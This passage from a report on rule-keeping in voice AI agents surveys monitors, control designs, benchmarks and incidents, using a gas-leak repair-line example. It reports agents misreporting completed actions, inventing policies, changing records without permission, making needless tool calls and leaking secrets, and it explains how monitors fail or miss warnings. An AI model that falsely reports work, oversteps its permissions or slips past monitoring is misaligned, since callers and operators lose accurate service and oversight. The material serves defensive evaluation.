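A handover can also lose details that a rule depends on. Shen and colleagues tested Qwen-Audio-Agent, which gives the backend a restatement of the request, with Nvidia's VoiceChat as the speaking model. This combination completed 5 percent of the Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 requests, compared with 16 percent for VoiceChat alone. DuplexAgent, which passes on the exact details and the format each tool requires, completed 47 percent. On the repair line, a loose restatement could turn "Friday, but only if my son can be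 there" into "Friday", and nothing in the backend's input would then prompt a question about the son.

### Answers that come before the result

The speaking model can also describe backend work that hasn't happened. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live saying "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any work has started, so the caller may wait for an answer that isn't coming. It is worse if the agent says "You're booked for Thursday" when the application has blocked the booking. The code has enforced the rule, but the caller still stays at home on Thursday for an engineer who won't arrive.

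SALMONN-duo's results suggest that better access to the backend doesn't solve this. Handing every turn to the backend barely reduced the share of conversations with an invented or misreported fact, while training that rewarded safe replies reduced it much more. Chen and colleagues similarly penalized their model for inventing a result and gave it a small reward for reporting that it had completed only part of a task.

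OpenAI's sample prompts tell GPT-Live not to guess a result while it waits and to describe an unclear outcome as unconfirmed. The application can support these rules by sending "Your appointment is confirmed" only after the booking system reports success. An operator that runs its own backend can also suppress the automatic acknowledgment GPT-Live gives when it hands over to that backend, although the model may still say something of its own.

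These measures make a false promise less likely but can't rule it out, because the speaking model still generates the wording. The operator can also send the caller a text message to check against, with details taken directly from the booking record. If the agent said Thursday and the message lists Friday, or if no message arrives, the caller has a reason to ask before the day of the visit.

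## How does a monitor watch a call and correct the speaker?

A monitor follows the conversation separately from the speaking model, so it can catch something that model has missed. For example, a caller might mention a smell of rotten eggs, which may mean a gas leak. The code that stops a wrong booking can't recognize that danger. The backend can, but only if the speaking model passes the remark on.

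### One alarm on the repair line

Suppose the caller has confirmed Friday at three, the backend is preparing the booking, and GPT-Live, the speaking model, is reading back the address. The caller cuts in with "Sorry, it just stinks of rotten eggs in here." GPT-Live stops talking, treats the remark as an aside, and returns to the address.

Meanwhile, the operator's server joins short fragments of the transcript as they arrive. Each time the text grows, a small, fast model of the kind OpenAI suggests for lightweight checks scans it for signs of danger. "Sorry, it just stinks" could be a complaint about the price, so the model raises the alarm only when the last few words arrive.

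The table estimates the timing of what happens next. The transcript delay and the time before the agent replies come from the trucking calls. The other times are assumptions: half a second for the monitor to decide, 1.5 seconds for a correction to change what the caller hears, and six seconds for the emergency message.

| Time since the caller's last word | What happens | What the caller has heard since the remark |
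|---|---|---|
| 1.1 seconds | The end of the remark reaches the monitor | Nothing |
| 1.6 seconds | The monitor raises an alarm, and the application blocks the booking and sends a correction | Nothing |
| 2 seconds | The speaking model carries on with the booking | The start of the wrong reply |
| 3.1 seconds | The correction takes effect | "Sorry about that." |
| 9.1 seconds | The application checks that the emergency message has played | The full message |

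If the monitor took three seconds to decide, the caller would hear about nine words of the wrong reply, such as "Sorry about that. Is it fourteen Mill Lane, Northgate?"

Correcting the speaking model doesn't stop the backend, so the application has to block the booking separately. It marks the request as blocked, and the booking function checks for that mark before acting on any request, including those already queued. The application then sends the speaking model an instruction such as "Stop the booking. The caller may be smelling gas. Give the emergency number now." OpenAI advises developers to write such instructions themselves and not to copy the caller's words into them. Otherwise, a caller could slip in text that the model would treat as an order from the operator.

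The server can acknowledge a correction that the caller never hears. If the emergency number doesn't appear in the agent's transcript within a few seconds, the application can play the approved recording instead.

It would be safer still to play the recording as soon as the monitor raises the alarm. At 1.6 seconds the speaking model's reply hasn't reached the caller, so the caller would hear none of it. This requires software that controls the audio playback, and a connection that only monitors the call can't control it.

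### Three ways to build a monitor

In *How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails*, LiveKit engineer Parmelee (2026) describes a monitor for a ride-sharing company's support line. Parmelee argues that safety rules in the agent's own prompt compete with its main job of holding a natural conversation. The design therefore gives those rules to a second model, which can be slower and more capable because the conversation doesn't wait for it.

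After every caller turn, the observer sends the caller's last ten turns to a second model, which answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the caller is in immediate danger or has made threats. If any answer is yes, the software adds a prepared instruction, marked as a policy alert, to the speaking model's context. The instruction names the tool to use, for example one that alerts the safety team.

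The alert reaches the speaking model only when it produces its next reply, which can be too late for a gas leak. The agent answers the remark about rotten eggs before the observer has finished, and the caller then has to respond before the agent speaks again. With LiveKit's median wait of 3.1 seconds before each reply, four seconds for the wrong reply and two for the caller's answer, the emergency message would start about 12 seconds after the remark. If the caller said nothing, it might not start. LiveKit also has a function that makes the agent speak without waiting for the caller. The guide uses it for the greeting, and an observer could use it for urgent alarms.

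This observer also ignores everything the agent says. It could detect a caller reporting a gas leak, but not an agent giving repair advice. It would see a caller's "yes" without the agent's question.

OpenAI's design for GPT-Live lets the operator's server correct the agent without waiting for another turn. The call's audio travels over one connection, and the server opens a second connection to the same session, which OpenAI calls a sideband. Through it, the server receives both speakers' transcripts, notices about backend work and copies of the audio. It can also send instructions that interrupt the agent mid-sentence. The server should connect at the start of the call, because if it connects later, it has to supply the earlier conversation from its own records.

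For the older, turn-based interface, OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a ready-made check on the agent's words. By default, it runs each time the transcript of a reply grows by 100 characters, which is about 18 words or seven seconds of speech. OpenAI notes that the text usually arrives faster than the audio plays, so the check can often stop a reply before the user hears the unsafe part. But if the text arrives five times faster, the first check still starts only after 1.4 seconds, when three or four words have played. Developers can shorten the interval.

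They can also turn off automatic replies in that interface and inspect the caller's words before the model answers. On the repair line, this would prevent the wrong reply altogether, but every turn would have to wait for the transcript and the check. This method also depends on clear turns, which GPT-Live doesn't have.

According to the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI checks what users say and what the model generates as a ChatGPT conversation unfolds. If a check finds something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

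This range of responses is useful because alarms differ in urgency. On the repair line, a steering instruction is enough when the agent has become long-winded, while a spoken message suits a gas leak, where ending the call would be the worst response. A caller may have no screen to look at, but the operator could text them the emergency number.

The card doesn't give figures for how well these safeguards work. The people OpenAI recruited to attack the models did so with the system-level safeguards switched off, and the card's scores measure the models' own answers. OpenAI designed the safeguards for dangers such as self-harm and biological weapons, so an operator can't assume they would react to a caller who reports a smell of gas.

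### Specialist models on medical calls

The most detailed account of monitors in real use comes from Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents call patients about matters such as medication and appointments. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of its system. A speaking model of 70 to 100 billion parameters holds the conversation, supported by specialist models that each have a narrow job, such as comparing a dose with the prescription or checking the patient's identity. The calls often last more than 20 minutes.

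Some specialists must finish before the speaking model can reply. If a patient asks about a hospital's visiting hours, for example, the speaking model has to wait while a specialist looks them up. To keep the average delay low, a detector first checks whether the question needs a lookup. Other specialists work while the conversation continues, and their findings reach the speaking model on a later turn. Ordinary code passes messages between the models, so the specialists write their answers in a fixed format that the code can read.

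The specialist closest to the repair line's gas warning decides when to bring in a nurse. It works in three stages:

1. A detector reads every turn for symptoms. It has to distinguish "my neck really hurts" from a problem at work that is "a pain in the neck".
2. If it finds one, the software adds a set of follow-up questions to the speaking model's prompt, and another model tracks which ones the patient has answered.
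3. A third model decides whether to transfer the call.

The follow-up questions reduce needless transfers, and the repair line would need something similar, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of caller turns would raise at least one false alarm in 26 percent of 60-turn calls. Questions take time, though, so a sensible compromise would be to play the emergency message at once when the signs are clear and to ask "Can you smell gas?" when they aren't.

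Hippocratic AI tested the whole Polaris system with more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, who played patients and then filled in a survey. The nurses playing patients reported nothing incorrect in the medical advice in 96.9 percent of cases, compared with 81.2 percent when human nurses made the calls. They rated 0.04 percent of Polaris's advice as likely to cause severe harm, and none of the human nurses' advice. The human nurses also scored higher on making patients feel listened to, at 94.5 percent compared with 89.8 percent for Polaris. Only 60 of the participants had calls with human nurses, and the company excluded conversations shorter than about four minutes.

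That test couldn't show how much the specialists contributed. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, the company's 2026 paper on version 4, compares the speaking model alone with the full system, which has more than thirty specialists. The table gives error rates for both and for GPT-4o.

| Task | GPT-4o | Speaking model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
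| Medication | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Bringing in a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Recognizing medical terms in speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

If the figures for bringing in a person are comparable, the specialists prevented 99 percent of the speaking model's errors, far more than prompts and reminders did in the studies of speaking models. But *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* combines audits of real calls, simulations and production measurements, so the columns may come from different tests. The last row shows that the specialists don't improve speech recognition. A specialist that reads the same faulty transcript as the speaking model can make the same mistake.

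Transfers also became rarer between June and August 2025, as the share of calls that needed a person immediately or within 24 hours fell from 3.4 to 0.77 percent. This is an improvement only if patients who need a nurse still reach one. The company reports that errors in transfer decisions also fell, from 0.32 percent in version 3 to 0.07 percent in version 4.

In *Voice, Safety, and Latency* (2026), company engineers Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri explain why they didn't rely on a single model. Early prototypes reached only about 80 percent accuracy on clinical questions, and a bigger model had the same problem. The prototypes had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently, missing a dangerous drug combination on one turn and a need for help on another. The engineers let some specialists block unsafe replies and had the rest intervene on later turns, so they could add checks without slowing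 every reply.

Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* page reports a time to first audio of 1.5 seconds for the newest version and 2.1 seconds for version 4, about twice the one-second budget in the version 4 paper. It also reports that the score for recognizing urgent symptoms and routing the patient rose from 95.56 to 99.75 percent.

The company ran all of these tests itself, and the results depend heavily on which test it used. In the paper, version 4 made the wrong decision about involving a person 0.07 percent of the time, but its score on the product page implies a failure rate of 4.4 percent. The comparison with people is also old, since the 81.16 percent rate of correct advice given for human clinicians in the version 4 paper is exactly the figure from the 2024 test. The specialists may still help, but an operator shouldn't expect a hundredfold improvement from adding a monitor to a different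 agent.

### What a monitor misses in a transcript

A monitor that reads text can't hear whether a caller is frightened or joking. It also depends on the transcript, which OpenAI calls "a rough guide" to what the user said. A speech-to-speech model might hear "gas" correctly while the monitor reads "glass".

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models that take audio can do better. They started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations of three to ten turns and made 24,000 new versions, each with a single turn replaced by an unsafe one. The unsafe turns covered eight categories, such as harassment, deception and self-harm, at five levels of severity. Models then scored each conversation's safety from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

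The main measure, sensitivity, is the drop in the average score at whichever severity level produces the smallest drop:

sensitivity = smallest value of (average score of safe conversations − average score at one severity level)

If safe conversations average 0.8 and the hardest level to detect averages 0.6, sensitivity is 0.2. A value of zero or less means the model can't separate that level from safe conversation on average.

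| Model | What it received | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, text only | Perfect transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1, text only | Transcript from the larger recognizer | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.1, text only | Transcript from the smaller recognizer | 0.288 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio and perfect transcript | 0.280 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and perfect transcript | 0.231 |
| MERaLiON | Audio only | 0.23 |

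With a perfect transcript, the text model was clearly the most sensitive. With real speech recognition, it lost more than a third of its sensitivity, although the larger recognizer got only about 2 percent of words wrong in unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that most of the evidence is in a few words, so a small error can remove it. The same would apply to "rotten eggs". An operator should therefore test a monitor on transcripts from its own phone line.

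On average, the audio models ranked conversations by severity more accurately when they had sound, with the largest gains for hate and deception. To test whether tone mattered, the researchers reversed short slices of the audio, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness. Some of the effects of tone remained, so the models were reacting to more than words. But tone didn't always improve their judgments, and it slightly reduced MERaLiON's sensitivity.

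Results from newer models were no clearer. In a further comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni's sensitivity rose from 0.03 with a transcript to 0.09 with audio, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.08 with either input and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored below zero with either. With audio and a perfect transcript, Qwen2-Audio scored 0.231 in the main results but −0.11 in this comparison, so the exact values may be unreliable. Judging by the scores, people did far better than any model. They recognized 97 percent of unsafe conversations, although they also marked 15 percent of safe ones as unsafe.

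These results support giving a monitor audio along with the transcript, not instead of it. GPT-Live's second connection supplies the audio copies such a monitor would need. For detecting a reported gas leak, recognizing the words accurately probably matters more than tone, but tone could help distinguish "this whole thing stinks" from a report of a real smell.

The study also found that a monitor's judgment can depend on where in a conversation the problem occurs. The text model's sensitivity to unsafe turns differed by 0.31 on average between the start and end of a conversation, even though no conversation had more than ten turns. Because a monitor is also a language model, a growing transcript may affect it as it affects the speaking model.

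Giving the monitor its rules again at every check, along with only the latest turns, should reduce this problem. LiveKit's observer works this way. However, a monitor that sees only the latest turns can't connect remarks made far apart, such as mentions of a headache in the fifth minute and an odd smell in the eighteenth. The application could keep a short list of possible warning signs and include it in each check.

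### When the speaking model ignores a correction

A correction is one more instruction to a model that may already be failing to follow its instructions. Being recent helps the correction, but only briefly. In *Style Amnesia*, GPT-4o's compliance with a replacement style roughly halved within two replies.

LiveKit's observer makes this worse by sending each type of alert only once per call, to keep the context short. If the speaking model misses the first alert about danger, the observer won't send another. It would also send nothing new if a caller reported a smell, aired the room and then smelled gas again ten minutes later. For urgent rules, the software should repeat the alert until it detects that the agent has acted, and allow a new alert when the caller reports a new danger.

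Training can make corrections more reliable. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Polaris's speaking model on conversations that included messages from the specialists, so that it learned to work them into its replies. They still list doing this as a difficulty, along with false alarms and conflicting advice from specialists. An operator that uses GPT-Live can't train it this way, which is another reason to use code and recordings for the most serious cases.

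### When an alarm comes too late

The caller may have changed the subject by the time a monitor raises an alarm. For example, a caller might ask which valve comes first in a repair and then go back to discussing Friday's appointment. A late instruction to refuse to give repair advice could make the agent refuse to discuss the appointment.

Polaris deletes specialists' messages that no longer fit the conversation. For GPT-Live, OpenAI tells developers to record which part of the transcript and which request each check examined, so the application can recognize an outdated result.

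A gas alarm should stay active until the emergency message has played in full, because the leak is still there after the caller changes the subject. A rule that deletes old messages could remove the most important one. Each type of alarm therefore needs its own condition for ending. A correction about repair advice, for example, can lapse once the caller moves on.

### When the monitor fails

The conversation sounds the same whether or not the monitor is working. In LiveKit's example, if the monitoring model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the software logs the failure and the call continues. The caller's next turn triggers a new check that includes the earlier remark, so one failure usually causes only a delay. If the service stays down, the rest of the call is unmonitored.

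OpenAI's answer for actions is to keep them blocked when a check fails or times out. The repair line would then stop taking bookings, which somebody would soon notice. Speech is harder, because blocking it would leave the caller in silence. Instead, the application could treat a missing check result after any caller turn as a fault and switch to a backup model. If that also failed, it could transfer the caller to a person.

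A monitor that runs normally but misses a remark is harder to detect, because its log looks the same as the log of a harmless call. An operator can place regular test calls that mention rotten eggs and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. The operator can also have a slower model or a person review recordings afterwards. Hippocratic AI scores every call automatically and has people review transcripts and reported incidents. Such reviews come too late to help the caller, but they are the only way to learn how often the monitor misses unscripted remarks.

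## How well do complete voice agents keep their rules?

An operator can find some failures before any customer calls. A user simulator can hold hundreds of complete calls with the agent, and software can then check each one against the operator's policy. Most published tests of this kind involve refunds, bookings and account changes, so they measure compliance with rules about actions more than with rules about what the agent says, such as a ban on repair advice or a duty to warn.

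### Calls scored by their result

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial voice agents on 278 customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Each agent had a written policy and a set of tools. GPT-4.1 wrote the caller's lines, and a speech synthesizer read them aloud. Calls could last up to 20 minutes. In the clean version, the caller had an American accent and never interrupted. The realistic version added noise, other accents, lost audio and interruptions.

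Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* passes an agent only if the agent leaves the company's records exactly as the task specifies and tells the caller everything the task calls for. On the repair line, this check would catch an agent that booked Thursday for a caller who wanted Friday. It could miss an agent that booked Friday without asking for confirmation, because the final record would be the same either way.

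The best voice agent, xAI's Grok, passed 51 percent of clean calls and 38 percent of realistic ones. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 49 and 35 percent, and Google's Gemini Live 31 and 26 percent. GPT-5, which worked in text and reasoned before answering, passed 85 percent of the same tasks.

Speech accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 54 percent, three points more than Grok on clean audio. Voice scores also jumped when xAI added reasoning to its speech model. According to *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the test, the best voice score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026. That is about 79 percent of the best text models' score.

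Results also vary with who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 52.1 percent for the model that Sierra scored at 67 percent. Because the two results differ by about 15 points, a lead of three or four points on either list means little.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live, with GPT-6 Astra as its backend, ranked first on Tau3, which includes spoken tasks in the same three industries. In the runs on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Live gets extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its backend. The results therefore apply to one combination of speaking model, backend and prompt, and an operator who changes any of the three needs to test again.

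A call can fail without the agent breaking a rule. Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls, all on tasks that models had passed under easier conditions. The agent caused 77 of the failures and the simulated caller caused the rest. Of the agent's failures, 29 came from reasoning errors, 26 from misheard words and 12 from made-up information. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool.

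Identity checks were the most common obstacle, because agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out. An agent that turns away a caller it can't identify fails the task but follows the rule against changing another customer's booking. Pass rates therefore don't measure how often an agent breaks its policy.

### Calls checked for policy violations

EVA-Bench comes closer to measuring that directly. Bogavelli and colleagues ran 12 voice agents through 213 scenarios at an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel office and an IT help desk, with five calls per scenario. They checked the database and also had a language model review each call for breaches of the agent's instructions. The model flagged at least one policy violation in 61 percent of calls. Common violations included inventing a policy and changing a record without the caller's explicit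 permission, which the repair line's action rule forbids.

| Agent | Type | Calls with a policy violation | Calls completed without the agent going silent or another breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with separate speech models | Cascaded | 28% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini with separate speech models | Cascaded | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech-to-speech | 78% | 95% |
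| GPT-Realtime-mini | Speech-to-speech | 88% | 97% |

The average rule-violation rate was 53 percent for the seven cascaded systems and 78 percent for the three speech-to-speech models. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that this doesn't show speech-to-speech models are worse at following instructions, because an agent that fails early in a call has fewer chances to break a rule. When they counted only completed calls, one cascaded system's rate rose from 48 to 63 percent.

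That can't explain GPT-5.4's lead, though. Even if all its violations happened in completed calls, the rate among those calls would be about 42 percent, still well below GPT-Realtime-1.5's. The two GPT-5.4 systems used the same speech recognizer, but the one with the smaller language model had more than twice the violation rate. An operator choosing a cascaded system may therefore gain more from a better language model than from any prompt change, though the better model was also slower.

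In five of the seven cascaded systems, more than half of the calls in which the agent went silent broke down after a caller reply of fewer than five words, often something like "Yes, that's correct." On the repair line, the agent should make the booking right after that kind of confirmation.

EVA-Bench also checks whether agents say names and numbers correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 once read out a ten-digit number with the last digit missing. An agent could make the same mistake with an emergency number, which is another reason to play a recording.

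The violation rates depend on an automatic judge, which makes mistakes. Its decisions about whether a call was faithful enough to pass reached a kappa of 0.86 with human reviewers, compared with 0.73 between two people. Because the reviewers rated faithfulness as a whole, this agreement is better evidence for the pass decisions than for each flagged violation.

An agent can also break a rule and still pass. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed the accuracy test, which combines the database check, faithfulness and correct speech, in 47 percent of calls. Only 31 percent of its calls had no flagged violation, so at least 16 percent must have passed despite having one. For an operator who considers a single breach serious, the relevant measure is the violation rate, not the pass rate.

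### When the right action is to do nothing

Some rules require an agent not to act. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial agents in 3,825 calls, most of them to banks, insurers, travel companies, healthcare providers and delivery firms. In a sixth setting, the agent guided a pedestrian through a city. Calls could last up to 20 minutes but averaged about five and a half.

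The agents that handled customer calls didn't have the company's detailed rules in their prompts. They had to recognize when a rule might apply and look it up, as a backend might do on the repair line. Looking up a rule keeps it recent when the agent uses it, but an agent that doesn't look won't see the rule at all. Some other restrictions were built into the tools, so the agent couldn't break them.

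Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, completing 49 percent of tasks, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 43 percent. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67 percent of travel tasks but only 20 percent of banking tasks, so operators can't use an average from other industries to predict results in their own.

In the customer calls, every agent except Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, which completed almost no tasks, made more tool calls than the task required in 50 to 83 percent of conversations. The excess was largest in travel, the domain where taking no action was most often correct. The extra tool calls may just be repeated lookups, but an agent inclined to act is poorly suited to following a rule that forbids acting, which supports putting such rules in code.

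How pleasantly a voice agent converses does not reliably indicate how well it keeps its rules or completes tasks. Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring background distractions and took turns reasonably well. In a separate comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), people preferred Gemini 3.1 Flash Live overall, but it completed 74.6 percent of tasks, while the highest-scoring model completed 94.7 percent.

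### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An operator needs an agent to handle the same kind of call consistently, which one good demonstration can't show. EVA-Bench and DuplexWorld both repeat each scenario to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. The table gives the chance of passing a single attempt, at least one of several attempts, and all of them.

| Agent | Test | One attempt | At least once | Every time |
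|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with separate speech models | EVA-Bench, five attempts | 50% | 81% | 22% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | EVA-Bench, five attempts | 47% | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | EVA-Bench, five attempts | 29% | 55% | 13% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | DuplexWorld, three attempts | 43% | 66% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | DuplexWorld, three attempts | 40% | 64% | 17% |

In EVA-Bench, the median gap between the rate of passing at least once and the rate of passing every time was 44 percentage points. The agent that did best on a single attempt wasn't the most consistent.

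The figures also suggest that some scenarios are easy for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and others nearly impossible. If it had the same 47 percent chance of passing each attempt at every scenario, it would pass all five attempts in about 2 percent of scenarios (0.47⁵) and at least one attempt in 96 percent. It actually passed all five in 28 percent and at least one in 71 percent, and failed every attempt in the remaining 29 percent.

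A few test calls will reveal a scenario that the agent always fails, and the operator can then fix it or send those callers to a person. Scenarios that the agent passes 80 percent of the time are more dangerous, because a short test can easily miss the failure. Three test calls in such a scenario will all pass about half the time.

### How realistic are simulated callers?

Simulated callers are easier to deal with than many real ones, who may be cold, frightened or determined to get repair advice. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller was more patient than real users and had a perfect memory. It also read the agent's words as text, so it never misheard them. EVA-Bench's caller doesn't systematically interrupt.

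Simulated callers also make mistakes, which can make an agent look worse than it is. Bogavelli and colleagues used software to check whether each caller had kept to its assigned goal, and reran the call if it hadn't. In a check of four systems, they had to repeat 12 percent of calls because of simulator errors. τ-Voice had no such check, and the simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures examined.

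The choice of caller can change a test's result considerably. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had three open full-duplex models talk to each other for a minute at a time. In one task, one model guarded a secret while the other tried to extract it. The same defender gave the secret away in 39 to 63 percent of conversations, depending on which model was attacking. The task is similar to the repair line's content rule, because the agent has something it mustn't say and a caller who wants to hear it. A test with one polite caller would give only one rate, which might fall outside that range.

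Recordings of real people avoid some of these problems but can't respond to the agent. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 uses recorded requests with real hesitations and changes of mind. Lin and colleagues found that the best system, GPT-Realtime, made exactly the right tool calls for 60 percent of them. When the speaker corrected a detail midway, as in "Thursday, no, Friday", GPT-Realtime succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a cascaded system built on GPT-4o. The requests came without an operator's policy, so the benchmark tests only one part of rule-keeping, acting on what the caller finally asked for.

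Agents can also fail because they mishear callers. In DuplexWorld, they misheard about one in six credentials spoken over a simulated phone line. An agent that mishears a credential can follow its rule for verifying identity correctly and still reject the right customer or look up the wrong one.

### GPT-Live's safety scores

OpenAI tested how well GPT-Live follows the rules it learned in safety training. The system card reports one set of results on audio from people who agreed to share their voice conversations, and another on artificial prompts that OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to speech. A higher score means safer replies.

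| Subject | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
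| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

GPT-Live improved in every category on the synthetic prompts, often by a lot. On the real prompts, it improved clearly on illicit behavior and self-harm and barely changed on three other subjects, but its score for handling users' emotional reliance on the model fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

OpenAI notes that this fall wasn't statistically significant. The result doesn't rule out chance, but it doesn't show that nothing got worse either. If the two models' results were independent, a six-point fall wouldn't be significant with fewer than about 270 prompts per model, and the card doesn't give the number of prompts.

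OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases in which the older models weren't yet giving ideal replies. Selecting cases by one model's failures tends to favor any other model, so the selection may explain part of GPT-Live's improvement in areas other than emotional reliance. GPT-Live scored lower on emotional reliance despite that advantage, which makes the fall harder to dismiss.

OpenAI attributes the difference between the two sets to their content. Synthetic prompts present a clear, deliberately constructed risk, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include users who keep trying to steer the model toward an unsafe answer. OpenAI says failures in these conversations can be "subtler and less severe, but still important." With emotional reliance, for example, a model can recognize one alarming request, but encouragement that sounds kind in any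 single reply may become harmful after an hour.

The explanation fits rule drift but doesn't demonstrate it. OpenAI reports no scores by conversation length, so the longer histories, the ambiguity and the persistent users could each be responsible. The test also scores a new reply to an existing conversation, so it can't show how GPT-Live's own earlier replies would have changed what the user said next.

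The scores also don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI made both sets difficult on purpose, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18 percent of emotional conversations go wrong. An operator can use the scores to compare GPT-Live with the older model, but not to predict what its own callers will experience.

### Claims about long sessions

When OpenAI opened GPT-Live to developers, it listed "long-session reliability" among the model's strengths and said the model retains context better in extended conversations, but it gave no figure for this. Retaining context also doesn't guarantee obeying a rule, as shown by the speech models that could state their instruction but didn't follow it.

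Independent tests that include GPT-Live don't settle how well it keeps its rules. Artificial Analysis scores whether it completes customer service tasks, and InteractionBench gave each system a single score across all its conversations. At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* pointed out.

Longer tests are starting to appear. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) introduces a benchmark with two parts. One plays 40 recorded human conversations, averaging 67 minutes, to each model. The other has a simulated partner talk with the model for up to 20 minutes. Every model hears the same recordings, but only the simulated partner can respond to what a model says, so those conversations differ between models. The benchmark tests whether models remain stable, which is necessary for keeping a rule but doesn't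 guarantee it.

Other developers' testing has the same gap. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports tests of whether the model keeps its persona for more than 20 turns, and 50 sessions in which people tried to provoke unsafe behavior. The paper acknowledges that its tests didn't include long spoken tasks in which the model also takes actions, or large-scale attacks of this kind.

### Toys and lawsuits

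For its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested toys that use language models to talk with children. It reported that the toys' safeguards mostly worked in short exchanges but weakened in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and it discussed sexual topics. FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies. FoloToy later put the bear back on sale.

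These tests show that a product on sale broke a content rule its maker surely wanted it to keep, and that this happened after a longer conversation. They can't show how much the length contributed, because testers who keep talking also raise riskier subjects and ask more leading questions, which give a toy more opportunities to fail.

Lawsuits give details of individual cases. In March 2026, a father sued Google in federal court in California over his son's suicide. The complaint alleges that Gemini, which the son also used through its voice mode, Gemini Live, drew him into a delusion and encouraged him to end his life. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

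These are allegations, and plaintiffs quote the passages that support their case. The two accounts could both be true. A model can give a hotline number in many replies and still break the rule behind it in others, so the number of referrals doesn't disprove the complaint, and a few terrible replies don't show that the safeguard never worked. Only the complete record could show whether Gemini's replies got worse as the conversations went on.

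An incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Ten reported failures could come from a thousand conversations or from ten million, and people report some kinds of failure far more than others. For example, a caller who gets dangerous advice from the repair line but comes to no harm has little reason to complain, and may not know that the agent broke a rule.

An operator can estimate how often its own agent breaks the rules by having people check a random sample of calls. If they find no breach in 300 calls, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. A line that takes 1,000 calls a day could still have up to ten breaches daily. Random sampling also provides almost no evidence about the gas warning, because 300 ordinary calls may not include anyone who smells gas.
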